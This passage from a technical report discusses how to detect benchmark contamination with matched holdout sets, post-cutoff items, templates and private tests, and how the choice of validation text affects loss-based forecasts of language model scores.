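| 10 | 71% | 57.1% |
| 40 | 91% | 59.1% |

In all three cases, the answers used to select the questions would show a solve rate of 60%. The shortfall appears only when new people attempt the questions.

Engstrom and colleagues did the equivalent for ImageNetV2 by having 40 workers rate each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this difference shrank the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6 (±1.5). The remaining gap could come from adaptivity or from other differences between the images. The correction also lowered the slope from 1.11 to 1.01 (±0.09), so there was no longer clear evidence that newer models lose less accuracy.

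The bias can also go the other way. If the candidate pool is easier than the benchmark, the matched set will be too easy, which may hide a leak. Measuring difficulty again after selection, using people or models that weren't involved in the selection, reveals both errors.

### How a harder set differs from a leak

Recht and colleagues also describe a simple model of how difficulty affects scores. Each model has a skill s, and the difficulty of the items follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then

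accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Applying its inverse, Φ⁻¹, puts accuracy on a scale where a harder set with the same spread of difficulty lowers every model by the same amount. Suppose that amount is 0.3 and none of the models has memorised anything.

| Score on the old set | Score on the new set | Drop |
|---|---|---|
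| 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| 90% | 84% | 6 points |

The drops differ even though no item leaked, so unequal drops alone don't show contamination. A new score well below the pattern set by the other models is better evidence. If another model fell from 75% on the old test to 55% on the new one, the difference in difficulty would explain only 10 of the 20 points.

This comparison fails if most of the models have benefited from the same leak, because their scores would drop on the new questions just as they would if those questions were harder. To tell the two causes apart, the forecaster needs test-takers who can't have seen the old questions, either models trained before the benchmark existed or people.

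Forecasters who test every model on the new set can tolerate some difference in difficulty, because the whole curve shifts and the forecast simply applies to the new set. Mixing old and new scores is worse because it can distort the trend. If the three models in the table are successive releases, their old scores rise by 15 points each time. A forecaster who used old scores for the first two and a new score for the third would see a rise of 15 points and then 9, and might conclude that progress was slowing.

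### Repeating the original recipe

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a holdout set of 1,205 new problems matched to GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new problem that took that many steps, without help from a language model. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed a check in which someone else solved the problem without seeing the intended answer, and 1,375 of these passed a final audit. Zhang and colleagues then dropped 170 more so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers even when the method is the same.

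Answer size and step count come from the problems and their solutions, so the noise that distorted ImageNetV2 matters less here. But they may not capture difficulty well, and Zhang and colleagues call their step count a rough estimate. They therefore compared the sets in three other ways:

- **Telling the sets apart.** Given four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
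- **Solving under time pressure.** In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- **Testing older models.** GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

Given these checks, the two sets probably don't differ much in difficulty, though 14 people are too few to detect a small difference. The results from the two older models add little evidence, because a weak model may fail most questions in both sets even if one set is much harder.

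The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 points. Haimes and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, report a largest drop of 13 points. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size scored lower on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of mid-2024 showed little or no drop. For a model that scores 80% on both sets, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so an 8-point drop is clear and a 3-point drop is borderline.

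Memorisation seems to explain only part of these gaps. Models that gave the GSM8K text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but there were clear exceptions. One Mistral model tuned for mathematics had one of the largest drops although it gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it received information about the correct reasoning steps through the reward model that scored its solutions during training. The Llemma models showed hardly any drop, although they had trained on a few GSM8K problems. A gap between a benchmark and its holdout can also arise if developers collect similar problems for training, or choose the version of a model that scores best on the benchmark.

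The strongest models may have shown no gap because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and it would be odd for the company to filter the data for that model alone. If they are right, the absence of a gap doesn't show that the training data was clean. By June 2024 the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K, so a leak could do little to raise their scores. The results also cover only models available by July 2024, which excludes the reasoning models that followed.

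Haimes and colleagues made a holdout for part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They call it a retro-holdout because they wrote it after the benchmark's release. They based each new question on a randomly drawn original, again without using language models, and kept revising until the set passed four tests. One test compares how similar in meaning the items within each set are. The table shows the other three, including the difficulty test, which they ran on three older models.

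| Test | Result | Expected if the sets are alike |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference, GPT-NeoX-20B | −1.3 ± 2.8 points | 0 |
| Accuracy difference, Babbage-002 | −1.2 ± 7.4 points | 0 |
| Accuracy difference, Davinci-002 | −3.3 ± 8.0 points | 0 |
| Trained classifier guesses which set an item is from | 53.7% correct | 50% |
| People pick the new item out of three | 31.3% correct | 33.3% |

Twenty newer models scored up to 16 points higher on the original questions than on the new ones. The gap was 8.5 points for Mistral 7B, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 13.1 for GPT-3.5, so here closed models also did worse on the new questions. One plausible reason for the difference from GSM1k is that TruthfulQA asks about separate facts, which even a strong model can't work out the way it can an arithmetic problem it has never seen.

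Haimes and colleagues conclude that any significant gap must come from exposure to the public benchmark or tuning against it. This is too strong, because passing a test means only that no difference was detected, and small samples make that more likely. For two of the three older models, the margins of error are nearly as large as Mistral 7B's gap. Haimes and colleagues also explain why old models' scores are a poor measure of difficulty. Someone who knows only primary-school mathematics will get similar marks on two exams if the hard questions are at secondary level in one and university level in the other. To improve the old models' scores, the researchers gave them example questions, allowed several answers and tried a more helpful prompt.

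They also applied their tests to 50 published GSM1k problems. The classifier could distinguish these from GSM8K problems slightly better than chance, although people had not been able to. Ideally, the comparison would use two random halves of one benchmark. The difference in wording means that GSM1k and GSM8K don't meet that standard, though it needn't change the difficulty.

Sometimes the original method of writing questions can't be repeated. TruthfulQA tested many of its draft questions on a version of GPT-3 and discarded those the model answered correctly. That version is no longer available, so Haimes and colleagues could make a holdout only for questions that hadn't gone through this filter. Their new questions will also be useful for only a limited time, since some went online at the start of 2024 and later models may have trained on them.

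### Items dated after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorised a question that didn't exist when its training data ended. A forecaster can collect dated questions from a regular source, such as a contest, and test each model only on those published after its training cutoff. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) does this with programming problems that contest sites have published since May 2023. On LeetCode, one of these sites, a 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored much lower on problems published after August 2023 than on earlier ones, and GPT-4o's scores fell for problems published from November, its official cutoff. Scores on problems from other sites stayed fairly steady across publication dates, as did most other models' scores.

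The drop could also come from harder contests. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) corrects for this with control models whose cutoffs come after every problem in the set. Publication date makes no sharp difference to whether these models could have seen a problem, so a fall in their scores reflects rising difficulty. The correction is

estimated leak = (target model's score before its cutoff − after) − (control models' score before the same date − after)

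For one DeepSeek-V3 model, the estimate was 5.1 points, with a confidence interval from −1.3 to 11.5. If a sharp cutoff had caused this, the effect should have been clearest with the dividing line at the model's July 2024 cutoff. It was clearer with the line in April or May, so the researchers don't claim to have found a leak. Solutions to the spring contests may have entered the training data gradually.

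A steady score across the cutoff is also weak evidence against contamination. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to write questions about papers known to be in the training data, and scores on these questions did not drop after the cutoff. It found that the same source material can produce very different score patterns depending on how it is turned into questions.

A new problem may still be solvable with a standard technique, because contest authors reuse them, and a model trained on thousands of similar problems may recognise the type. Angulo and colleagues treat this as a separate form of contamination, because choosing items from after the cutoff doesn't prevent it. Each new model also has a later cutoff, so a forecaster fitting a trend to several models may have only a few recent items that are unseen by all of them. Using a different window for each model avoids that shortage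 but brings back the problem of comparing scores from sets of unequal difficulty.

### Variants from templates

A template replaces the details of a question with blanks that a program can fill in. For example:

*A school buys b boxes of a pens and hands out c of them. How many pens are left?*

A test question can be a template whose answer is always ab − c, whatever numbers replace the letters. Srivastava and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2024, in which a program generates new numbers for each test and never uses them again. A model that has only memorized the original answer will fail the new question. The small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on MATH problems failed as soon as the numbers changed.

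The variants are still solved in exactly the same way as the original question, so a model that has learned to multiply and subtract whenever it meets this kind of sentence will do well on all of them. Zhang and colleagues add that such variants cover only a tiny part of the possible problems, so they had people write new problems.

Difficulty can change too. With a = 10, b = 6 and c = 20, the answer is 40, and most people could work it out in their heads. With a = 17, b = 38 and c = 259, the answer is 387, which takes more work. A program that draws numbers at random may produce mostly questions like the second, and a drop in score would then partly reflect harder arithmetic. The new numbers should therefore follow the same distribution as those in the original benchmark. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* warns that rewording also tends to change a benchmark's difficulty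 and make it less useful.

Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing how to change the original questions before scoring any model. The changes might include new names, new numbers or an extra sentence that doesn't affect the answer. The evaluator then reports the difference in scores between the original and changed questions, with a confidence interval. The extra sentence needs care because it can distract even a model that has never seen the original question. Testing people on both versions can show how much harder the sentence makes the question.

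### Items kept private

Test developers can combine any of the other methods with privacy by keeping the items off the web and running the tests themselves. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k in this way, but to test closed models they had to send the problems to the companies that run them. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on these requests, but as a safeguard they kept a few additional problems that they never sent to anyone. They also promised to publish everything once three open models from different families reached 95%, or in June 2025 if that came first. That date has passed, so forecasters should no longer assume that newer models haven't seen GSM1k.

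*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses Financial Touchstone, a set of questions about annual reports. Its author kept the questions and answers private until publication. The study tests twenty models from ten providers and checks for remaining contamination by comparing models with different training cutoffs. Companies usually publish their annual reports, though, so the figures may still be in a model's training data.

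A test set can also be hidden from one developer but not from another. If a company paid for the questions, helped to check them or ran the tests on its own computers, its scores need a separate note. Repeated testing is a subtler form of access. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error of a score is 1.4 points. If a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model and reports the best score, chance adds about 2.7 points if the versions' errors are independent, and less if they tend to fail the same questions, as versions of one model usually do. Limiting the number of submissions, or rounding reported scores to the nearest few points, makes repeated testing harder to exploit.

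Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) proposes protected pools of questions that an independent body keeps renewing, with public rules for writing, checking and replacing them. Outsiders could then judge the process without seeing the questions, but they would still depend on good internal checks to catch a wrong answer key.

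### A second benchmark of the same skill

Using an existing benchmark as the holdout takes the least work. The forecaster chooses one that tests the same skill, keeps it out of the fit and checks whether models that do well on the original benchmark also do well on the holdout. Spiesberger and colleagues used HumanEval in this way alongside MBPP. A developer can also hold out a benchmark during training by never using it to choose data or settings. This guards against adaptivity, though test items may still have leaked into the training data.

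Two public benchmarks can share sources, leaks and a question format that models have trained on. A drop in score from one to the other also can't measure how inflated the first score was, because nobody matched the two sets in difficulty. Recht and colleagues chose not to use another collection of photographs partly for this reason. Each collection has its own biases, and objects such as cars and mobile phones had changed in appearance since the original researchers gathered their images.

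Comparing models' ranks makes more sense than comparing their scores. If a model ranks third of thirty on one benchmark and eighteenth on another, the first score deserves a closer look, although the gap could reflect a real difference in strengths. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* found that rankings also disagree when models have had unequal amounts of relevant training, so large changes in rank may be common even without leaked test questions.

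A second benchmark is most useful to a forecaster who cares about the wider skill. Training on MuSR stories raised scores on unseen MuSR stories, so a perfectly matched holdout would not have shown that the gain was narrow. A different benchmark could in principle show this, provided the models score well above chance on it.

### A procedure

For a forecaster who wants to build a new set, the steps below combine these methods. The running example is a holdout for GSM8K.

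1. **Write down the domain.** Before looking at any model's score, state the skill in one sentence, such as "solving word problems that need only the four basic operations and have a positive whole number as the answer". Then list the features that new items should share with the old ones. Haimes and colleagues suggest recording common phrases, the number of answer options, the release date and even the kinds of mistake in the original, because a cleaner set might be easier. Items shouldn't mention events that happened after the benchmark's release.

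2. **Sample from sources the benchmark did not use.** New writers, other textbooks and later examinations all reduce the chance of overlap. They also make a difference in difficulty more likely, which is why Recht and colleagues went back to Flickr. Drawing on several sources and recording which item came from where lets the forecaster see whether one of them is unusually hard. It is sensible to collect many more items than the final set needs. Zhang and colleagues kept 57% of their drafts.

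3. **Remove duplicates by meaning.** Use an embedding search and a judge to compare every candidate with the old benchmark, with the other candidates and with any training data that is open to search. Two candidates that differ only in their numbers should count as one item, or a single template may have too much influence on the score.

4. **Match difficulty on test-takers who can't have seen either set.** People are usually the best choice, because models old enough to qualify are often too weak. A newer model with public training data can help if a search finds neither set in it. Use one group's answers to select the items and a second group's answers to check the result, so that lucky ratings don't carry over. Decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable. If people solve about 70% of the questions and each set has 1,200 of them with one answer to each, the 95% margin on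 the difference is about 3.7 points. A forecaster who needs to measure an inflation of 3 points would need more questions.

5. **Test all the models, then retire the items.** Run every model in the forecast on both sets with the same prompt and settings, and report the difference with its margin of error. Keep a record of who has seen the items, including companies that received them as requests, and hold back a small reserve that nobody outside the project sees. Esposito and Zhang's formula suggests when an item has stopped being useful:

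   usefulness = φ(difficulty − ability of the best models) × (1 − exposure)

Here the function φ is highest when difficulty equals ability, and exposure runs from 0 for a secret item to 1 for one that developers or their models can fully predict. An item loses its value when it becomes too easy for models or when it leaks. If evaluators test several models on both the old and the new items before replacing a set, they can put scores from before and after the change on the same curve. They can then publish the retired items so that other people can check the answers and the matching.

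## Which text should validation loss be measured on?

Developers usually measure validation loss on a held-out slice of the training corpus. They can also use recent natural text from the benchmark's domain, such as new code for a coding benchmark, or the benchmark's own questions with their reference answers. Sun and colleagues use synthetic text written for the purpose.

The choice of validation text can change a conclusion even when the models stay the same. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) estimates how many parameters give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. The estimate differed between validation sets by more than 30% at the smallest compute budget and by more than 10% at the three largest. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) compares models that read tokens with models that read single bytes. At one compute budget, the same model ranked last of six in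 bits per byte on one validation set and second on another.

### Overlap and changes in the training mixture

The three kinds of natural text have different weaknesses.

| Text | Overlap with training data | Effect of a change in the training mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out training documents | Low for the developer's own models if near-copies are removed; unknown for other developers' models | The text itself changes if the developer draws a new slice; if not, it may no longer resemble the training data |
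| Recent text from the domain | Low for models whose training data ended earlier, except where new pages copy old ones | The text stays the same, and models trained on more of the domain have a lower loss |
| Benchmark questions and answers | High for public benchmarks | Training on the test task can lower the loss without any leak |

Suppose a developer trains model A on 90% web text and 10% mathematics, and model B on 70% web text and 30% mathematics. These are their losses in nats per token, with the same tokenizer:

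| Model | Web text | Mathematics | Held-out slice of A's mixture | Held-out slice of B's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.50 | 1.80 | 2.43 | 2.29 |
| B | 2.54 | 1.50 | 2.44 | 2.23 |

Model B predicts mathematics much better than model A, but the two are almost tied on the slice of A's mixture. If the developer tests each model on a slice of its own mixture, B leads by 0.20. Model A's loss is 0.14 lower on B's slice than on its own, so most of that lead comes from the difference in text. B's slice contains more mathematics, which is easier to predict here.

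Loss can also fall at different rates on different kinds of text as models get larger, even when the training mixture is fixed. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (Li, Gu and Zhang, 2026) trained models of three sizes on one mix of mathematics and knowledge text. After 2,000 training steps, the large model's improvement over the small one was about 2.4 times the medium model's on mathematics and about 4.3 times on knowledge text. A curve fitted to the average loss therefore depends on how much of each kind of text the validation set contains.

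### Recent text from the benchmark's domain

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the first broad case for measuring loss on domain text. The title refers to compression because a model that assigns probability p to a text can in principle store it in −log₂ p bits, so a lower loss means a smaller compressed file. The paper compared bits per character, which works like bits per byte, with benchmark scores for 31 public base models from many developers.

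| Area | Text | Collected from | Characters | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | September–October 2023 | 131 million | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU |
| Coding | GitHub code, mainly Python | June–September 2023 | 98 million | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics preprints | September–October 2023 | 101 million | GSM8K, MATH, SAT-Math, MMLU's mathematics questions |

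Huang and colleagues didn't know what most of the models had trained on, so they used the newest text available. Overlap with the training data is therefore unlikely for the older models, but less so for models released in 2024, such as Jamba and StarCoder2. New repositories also often contain old code. The researchers gave every model the same 1,900-token context, because models predict the next word better when they see more of the preceding text and because the benchmark questions were all short.

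Huang and colleagues left out the list of answer options when scoring MMLU, which reduces the advantage of models trained on that format. They also ran the Min-K% membership test on the benchmarks' test questions, and on the training questions where these existed. GSM8K and MATH were far more predictable for the three Qwen models than for the others. Huang and colleagues concluded that the Qwen models may have been trained on both benchmarks' training problems and on the MATH test problems, so they excluded these models from the mathematics fit. The Qwen models' scores were generally above the line fitted to the other models, as one would expect from contamination.

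A model that passes this check may still be contaminated. In Lau and colleagues' comparison of membership tests, Min-K% was only a little better than guessing. The DeepSeek-Coder models were also consistently above the line for coding. Huang and colleagues suspected that these models had trained on private data similar to HumanEval and MBPP, but had no reliable way to find out.

Averaged over all areas, scores and bits per character had a correlation of −0.93, and a straight-line fit was typically off by 3.1 points. The correlation was about −0.95 within each area. Among single benchmarks, it was −0.95 for TriviaQA, −0.89 for MMLU and −0.88 for HellaSwag, where average accuracy was already above 80%, leaving little room to separate the models.

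Loss predicted benchmark scores better when the text matched what the benchmark tested. Replacing web pages with textbooks strengthened the MMLU correlation from −0.89 to −0.93. Of the coding benchmarks, DS-1000 had the strongest correlation, at −0.946, probably because it tests data science and much of the recent Python code came from that field. The correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues used web pages to predict mathematics scores, or code to predict knowledge scores. For GSM8K problems that models solved by writing short programs, a mixture of code and mathematics text predicted scores better than either alone.

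About 3 million characters were enough for a stable result in the knowledge area, so it is practical for a forecaster to collect new text for each generation of models. New text is needed because any model trained since 2024 may have seen the original corpora. The study covers only base models and short contexts. It also leaves out models too weak to do the tasks, and those are the models for which a forecaster would most like to use loss instead of scores.

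A correlation of −0.93 across such varied models is weak evidence that the predictions can rank models of similar ability. If each predicted score has an independent error of 3.1 points, the difference between two predictions has an error of 3.1 × √2, or 4.4 points. The predicted order is then right about 99% of the time when the predictions are 10 points apart, but only about 59% of the time when they are 1 point apart.

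### A straight line or a curve?

The straight line did not hold for newer code models. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested several of them in the original setting, with three Python benchmarks, and found no clear correlation. They suspected that the benchmarks were too narrow and that some models had an advantage because they had seen instructions and answers in pretraining.

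They therefore built a wider collection of benchmarks, covering code generation, repair, explanation and reasoning in several languages. To measure the loss, they collected GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024 and removed near-duplicates. They filtered the code by fixed rules because a model-based filter might favour models from the same family. The final set has about 17 million characters in nine languages, 41% of them in Python.

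Before testing, Xuyang and colleagues gave every model a short round of training, which they call format annealing, on 4,995 examples laid out like the benchmark questions. They stopped training a model once no more than 1% of its answers to a Python benchmark were empty. StarCoder2-3B went from 136 empty answers to 1. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned models for a similar purpose, but Xuyang and colleagues used far fewer examples because they wanted to teach the format without adding knowledge.

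After these changes, the logarithm of the average score fell in a straight line as bits per character rose:

log(score) = u − v × (bits per character)

The correlation was −0.956 and the typical error was 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a straight line through the scores themselves. The 0.057 seems to be in units of the logarithm, so the two errors are not directly comparable. But if the logarithm is natural, 0.057 is at most about 6 points, and the curve still fits better than the line.

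The shape of the curve matters most to a forecaster when predicting scores beyond the range of existing models. Suppose one model scores 20% at 0.50 bits per character and a better one scores 40% at 0.40. The table extends three curves through these two points. The sigmoid has a floor of zero because guessing doesn't help when a model has to write code.

| Bits per character | Straight line | Logarithm of score | Sigmoid |
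|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.40 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 80% | 64% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 160% | 83% |

The logarithmic form must eventually fail, because it predicts scores above 100%. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was a short stretch of their curve, seen only in models with low bits per character. The straight line and the logarithmic curve could instead both be parts of a sigmoid. When the loss is well above the midpoint b, the sigmoid is close to exp(−a(L − b)), which is the logarithmic form, and near the midpoint it is almost straight. That would explain why two careful studies disagree, since they covered different models and benchmarks of different difficulty.

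The fit was worse for single tasks and languages. Code repair had the most scatter, which Xuyang and colleagues attribute to its few, difficult test cases, and SQL fitted worse than Python. When they repeated the main comparison on a private company's code, the correlation was the same but the typical error rose from 5.7% to 9%, so two sets of unseen code are not interchangeable either.

### Loss on the reference answers

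Measuring loss on the benchmark's own items removes the need to find other text that matches the skill. Forecasters can use the task loss from Bhagia and colleagues' model ladder, which is computed only on the reference answer. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) used this loss for benchmarks such as GSM8K, TriviaQA and HumanEval, where their small models scored close to chance.

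The drawback is that the loss also depends on how the reference answer is written. Suppose a worked solution has 98 tokens of explanation with a loss of 0.5 nats each and 2 tokens of final answer with a loss of 2 nats each, for an average of 0.53. If one new model predicts the final answer much better, reducing the loss on those 2 tokens to 0.2, the average falls by only 0.036. If another model only predicts the writing style of the explanations better, reducing their loss to 0.4, the average falls by 0.098. The second model has the lower average loss, although it predicts the final answer no better than the original model did.

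Measuring loss only on the final answer avoids this, but a model that tends to write "The journey takes 155 minutes" may give a low probability to a reference answer of just "155". And if the final answer follows the reference explanation, the model doesn't have to solve the problem to predict the answer.

Style matters less when all the models come from one developer and have trained on similar data. When the models come from different developers, a difference in how familiar they are with a style can look like a difference in skill. For example, one developer may have added thousands of solutions in GSM8K's style to its training data, which lowers the loss on GSM8K's reference solutions in particular. Overlap between the training data and the validation text is a more serious problem, because leaked text can lower the loss long before it raises the benchmark score, as it did in Schaeffer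 and colleagues' small models.

### Yandex's comparison

Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares all three kinds of text. The report describes how the Russian technology company trained an open language model with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. To choose the learning rate and the batch size (the number of tokens processed between updates), Yandex trained models of about 5 and 10 billion parameters on 100 to 600 billion tokens. For each model size and quantity of data, it fitted loss as a function of the two settings and found the minimum. It then extrapolated from these best settings to the full model.

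At first, Yandex measured the loss on held-out training documents. To check the settings this predicted, it trained a model with them on 2 trillion tokens and another with half the batch size and a recalculated learning rate. The second model's average benchmark score was higher, at 64.44% compared with 63.98%, which suggests the predicted settings were not close to the best. It did significantly better on ten benchmarks and worse on one, with no significant difference on the other 48. With 59 comparisons at a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant differences, so ten improvements probably reflect a real difference between the two models. Some of that difference could still be luck in training, which can affect many benchmarks at once.

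Yandex then ranked models by validation loss and by average benchmark score, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

| Text used for the loss | Agreement with benchmark ranking |
|---|---|
| Held-out training documents | 42% |
| Selected code | 94% |
| Selected benchmark data | 93% |
| Selected web text | 87% |

The choice of text also changed the predicted best learning rate. At a batch size of 33 million tokens, it was 0.00051 with the held-out documents and 0.00082, about 60% higher, with the alternative texts. The 0.00082 is an average over several of the strongest sets, because no single one was clearly best. Their predictions had a standard deviation of 0.00021, so the predicted rate still varied a lot among texts that all ranked the models well.

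Yandex doesn't explain how it calculated agreement. If 42% is the share of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, it is slightly worse than the 50% expected from random rankings. If it is a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau, the rankings put 71% of pairs in the same order, which is poor but still useful. The other three figures are high either way.

They are also biased upward, because Yandex chose the code sets for their agreement with programming benchmarks, and the word "selected" suggests that it chose the other two kinds in a similar way. The bias can be larger when fewer models are ranked. With five models there are 120 possible rankings, and 5 of them agree with the benchmark ranking on at least 9 of the 10 pairs. A validation set unrelated to the scores would reach 90% agreement about 4% of the time, and the best of 20 such sets would reach it 57% of the time.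 With ten models, the chance that at least one of 20 unrelated sets reaches 90% is about 0.4%. Yandex doesn't report how many models it ranked or how many sets it tried.

A fairer comparison would choose the sets using some of the models and measure agreement on the rest. It would also leave the benchmarks in the validation set out of the average score, so that the same questions don't count toward both the loss and the score. Without these changes, 94% is probably too high an estimate of how well the selected code would rank a new group of models. The case against the held-out documents still stands, because they had already led to settings that Yandex could improve on.

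Yandex also tested its final settings against its older baseline settings, using the same data and architecture and 2 trillion tokens. The average score rose from 68.6% to 69.1%. Scores rose by 3.3 points in mathematics and about 1 in factual knowledge, but fell by 1.3 in programming and 1 on MMLU-Pro. This suggests that the best settings differ between skills, in which case no single text can rank models correctly for all of them. However, the comparison did not directly test one predicted learning rate against the other.

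### One curve for many training runs

Qin and colleagues found that loss on documents held out from the training corpus predicted benchmark results well. To learn how much a developer gains from reusing data when fresh text runs out, they trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on samples of Dolma-3, a public corpus. They trained each model on its sample once, repeatedly, or together with paraphrases of the same documents. They measured the loss on 5 million other documents from Dolma-3.

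They then plotted two kinds of benchmark result against this loss: the bits per byte of reference answers on tasks that were too hard for the models, and accuracy on five easier tasks, including HellaSwag and the reading tests RACE and SQuAD. In both plots, the models fell on a single curve, regardless of their size or how Qin and colleagues had extended the data. The same was true of each benchmark separately. They conclude that validation loss is a "sufficient statistic" for downstream capability, meaning that once the loss is known, a model's size and training method add no information about its benchmark scores.

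The paraphrases make this result stronger than repetition alone would. A small language model rewrote the documents as questions, lists of frequently asked questions, tables, and mathematical or encyclopedic text. Qin and colleagues did not see the models trained on these paraphrases rise above the curve, even though question-and-answer text might be expected to help more with question-and-answer benchmarks than with predicting ordinary documents. However, they judged the fit from the plots and did not report how far these models were from the others at the same loss.

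### Does varied training data explain the disagreement?

An obvious explanation for the different results is that Qin and colleagues kept the composition of their fresh data fixed. If all the models train on the same mixture, their skills should improve together, and validation loss on any reasonable text will reflect this. When the mixture varies, a model can improve at mathematics while getting slightly worse at web text, as in the example of models A and B.

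| Study | What differed between the models | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Developer, data, tokenizer and size | Recent text from the domain | Correlation of −0.93 |
| Qin and colleagues | Size, amount of data, repetition and paraphrasing | Held-out training documents | One curve |
| Li and colleagues | Size, training step and mixture | More than 200 validation sets | Low prediction error |
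| Yandex | Not stated for the ranking | Held-out training documents | 42% agreement |

The work of Li and colleagues supports this explanation. They started from one mixture of English, Chinese, code, mathematics and knowledge text, and raised or lowered the share of each by 20% during the last 20 billion tokens of training. To predict benchmark accuracy, they replaced the single loss in the link function with a weighted sum of many losses:

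accuracy = C + A / (1 + exp(k₁L₁ + k₂L₂ + … + k_N L_N + B))

Here each L is the loss on a different validation set, and the weights k are fitted separately for each benchmark. They report that an accurate fit needed more than 200 validation sets.

The number should not be taken too literally. Li and colleagues fitted the formula to 80 checkpoints (saved states of models during training) and tested it on 20 others. With more than 200 weights and only 80 observations, many different sets of weights can fit equally well. The test checkpoints came from the same collection as the others, so low error on them is weak evidence about models trained differently. The formula was still useful for choosing data. A larger model, with 55 billion parameters, had a weighted average score of 53.2% with the mixture the formula recommended, compared with 52.6% for the best competing method and 49.6% for a mixture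 designed by hand.

Huang and colleagues' models had much more varied training data than Li and colleagues' models, yet loss on one corpus per area still correlated strongly with benchmark scores. This limits how much varied training data can explain weak correlations. Varied data seems to weaken the correlation most when the validation text doesn't match the skill being tested. The weak correlation between loss on web text and mathematics scores fits this pattern.

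It is also unclear whether the training data mixture varied in Yandex's comparison. The experiments behind its learning-rate predictions varied model size, amount of data, learning rate and batch size. If the ranked models came from those experiments and shared one mixture, a difference in mixture can't be the reason for the 42%.

The spread of scores may matter as much as the training data. Qin and colleagues' largest model has more than 40 times as many parameters as their smallest, so a plot can show one clean curve even if the loss often puts neighbouring models in the wrong order. Models that differ only in learning rate can have very similar scores. The two settings Yandex compared directly differed by less than half a point in average score. If the errors in Huang and colleagues' fit applied to a group of models whose predicted scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation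 in that group would be about −0.3 instead of −0.93. Errors within one developer's models are probably smaller, but the differences to detect are smaller too.

Tuning may also contribute. Qin and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay that gave the lowest validation loss, using a full search at two model sizes and smaller searches at the others. Their curve is therefore weak evidence about whether loss can identify the learning rate best for benchmarks, which is what Yandex needed to know. A learning rate can slightly lower loss on the training distribution while making the model slightly worse at the tasks, and a search guided by that loss would not reveal the decline.

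The published results can't separate these explanations. An experiment could train two groups of models with a similar spread of benchmark scores, one on a single data mixture with different learning rates and the other on different mixtures with well-tuned settings. If loss on held-out training documents ranked the first group correctly and the second badly, varied training data would be the main cause. If it ranked both badly, the small differences in score would be a better explanation.

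A forecaster can run an easier check on existing models by fitting the link function, then comparing each model's actual score with the curve to see whether the errors vary with the training mixture. If models trained on more code consistently score above the curve on a coding benchmark, the validation loss doesn't capture part of their skill, and a forecast for another model trained on a lot of code will probably be too low.

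## Why do sets built from one benchmark and sets built from a whole domain lead to different conclusions?

A benchmark score mixes the skill a forecaster cares about with effects that belong only to that benchmark. A simple model separates them:

score = domain skill + benchmark-specific part + noise

For a mathematics benchmark, domain skill is the model's general mathematical ability, expressed on the same scale as the score. The specific part is what the model gains or loses from the benchmark's format, its topics and any exposure to its questions in training. Noise is luck, such as which questions ended up in the test. A benchmark-level set keeps the specific part, which a domain-level set is meant to average out.

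### How much averaging removes

Suppose the specific part varies between models with a standard deviation of 6 points, so its variance is 36. If a forecaster averages k benchmarks whose specific parts have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance that remains is

(36 / k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Benchmarks | Correlation of specific parts | Remaining variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
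| 1 | – | 36 | 6.0 points |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 3.5 points |
| 3 | 0.3 | 19.2 | 4.4 points |
| 3 | 0.8 | 31.2 | 5.6 points |

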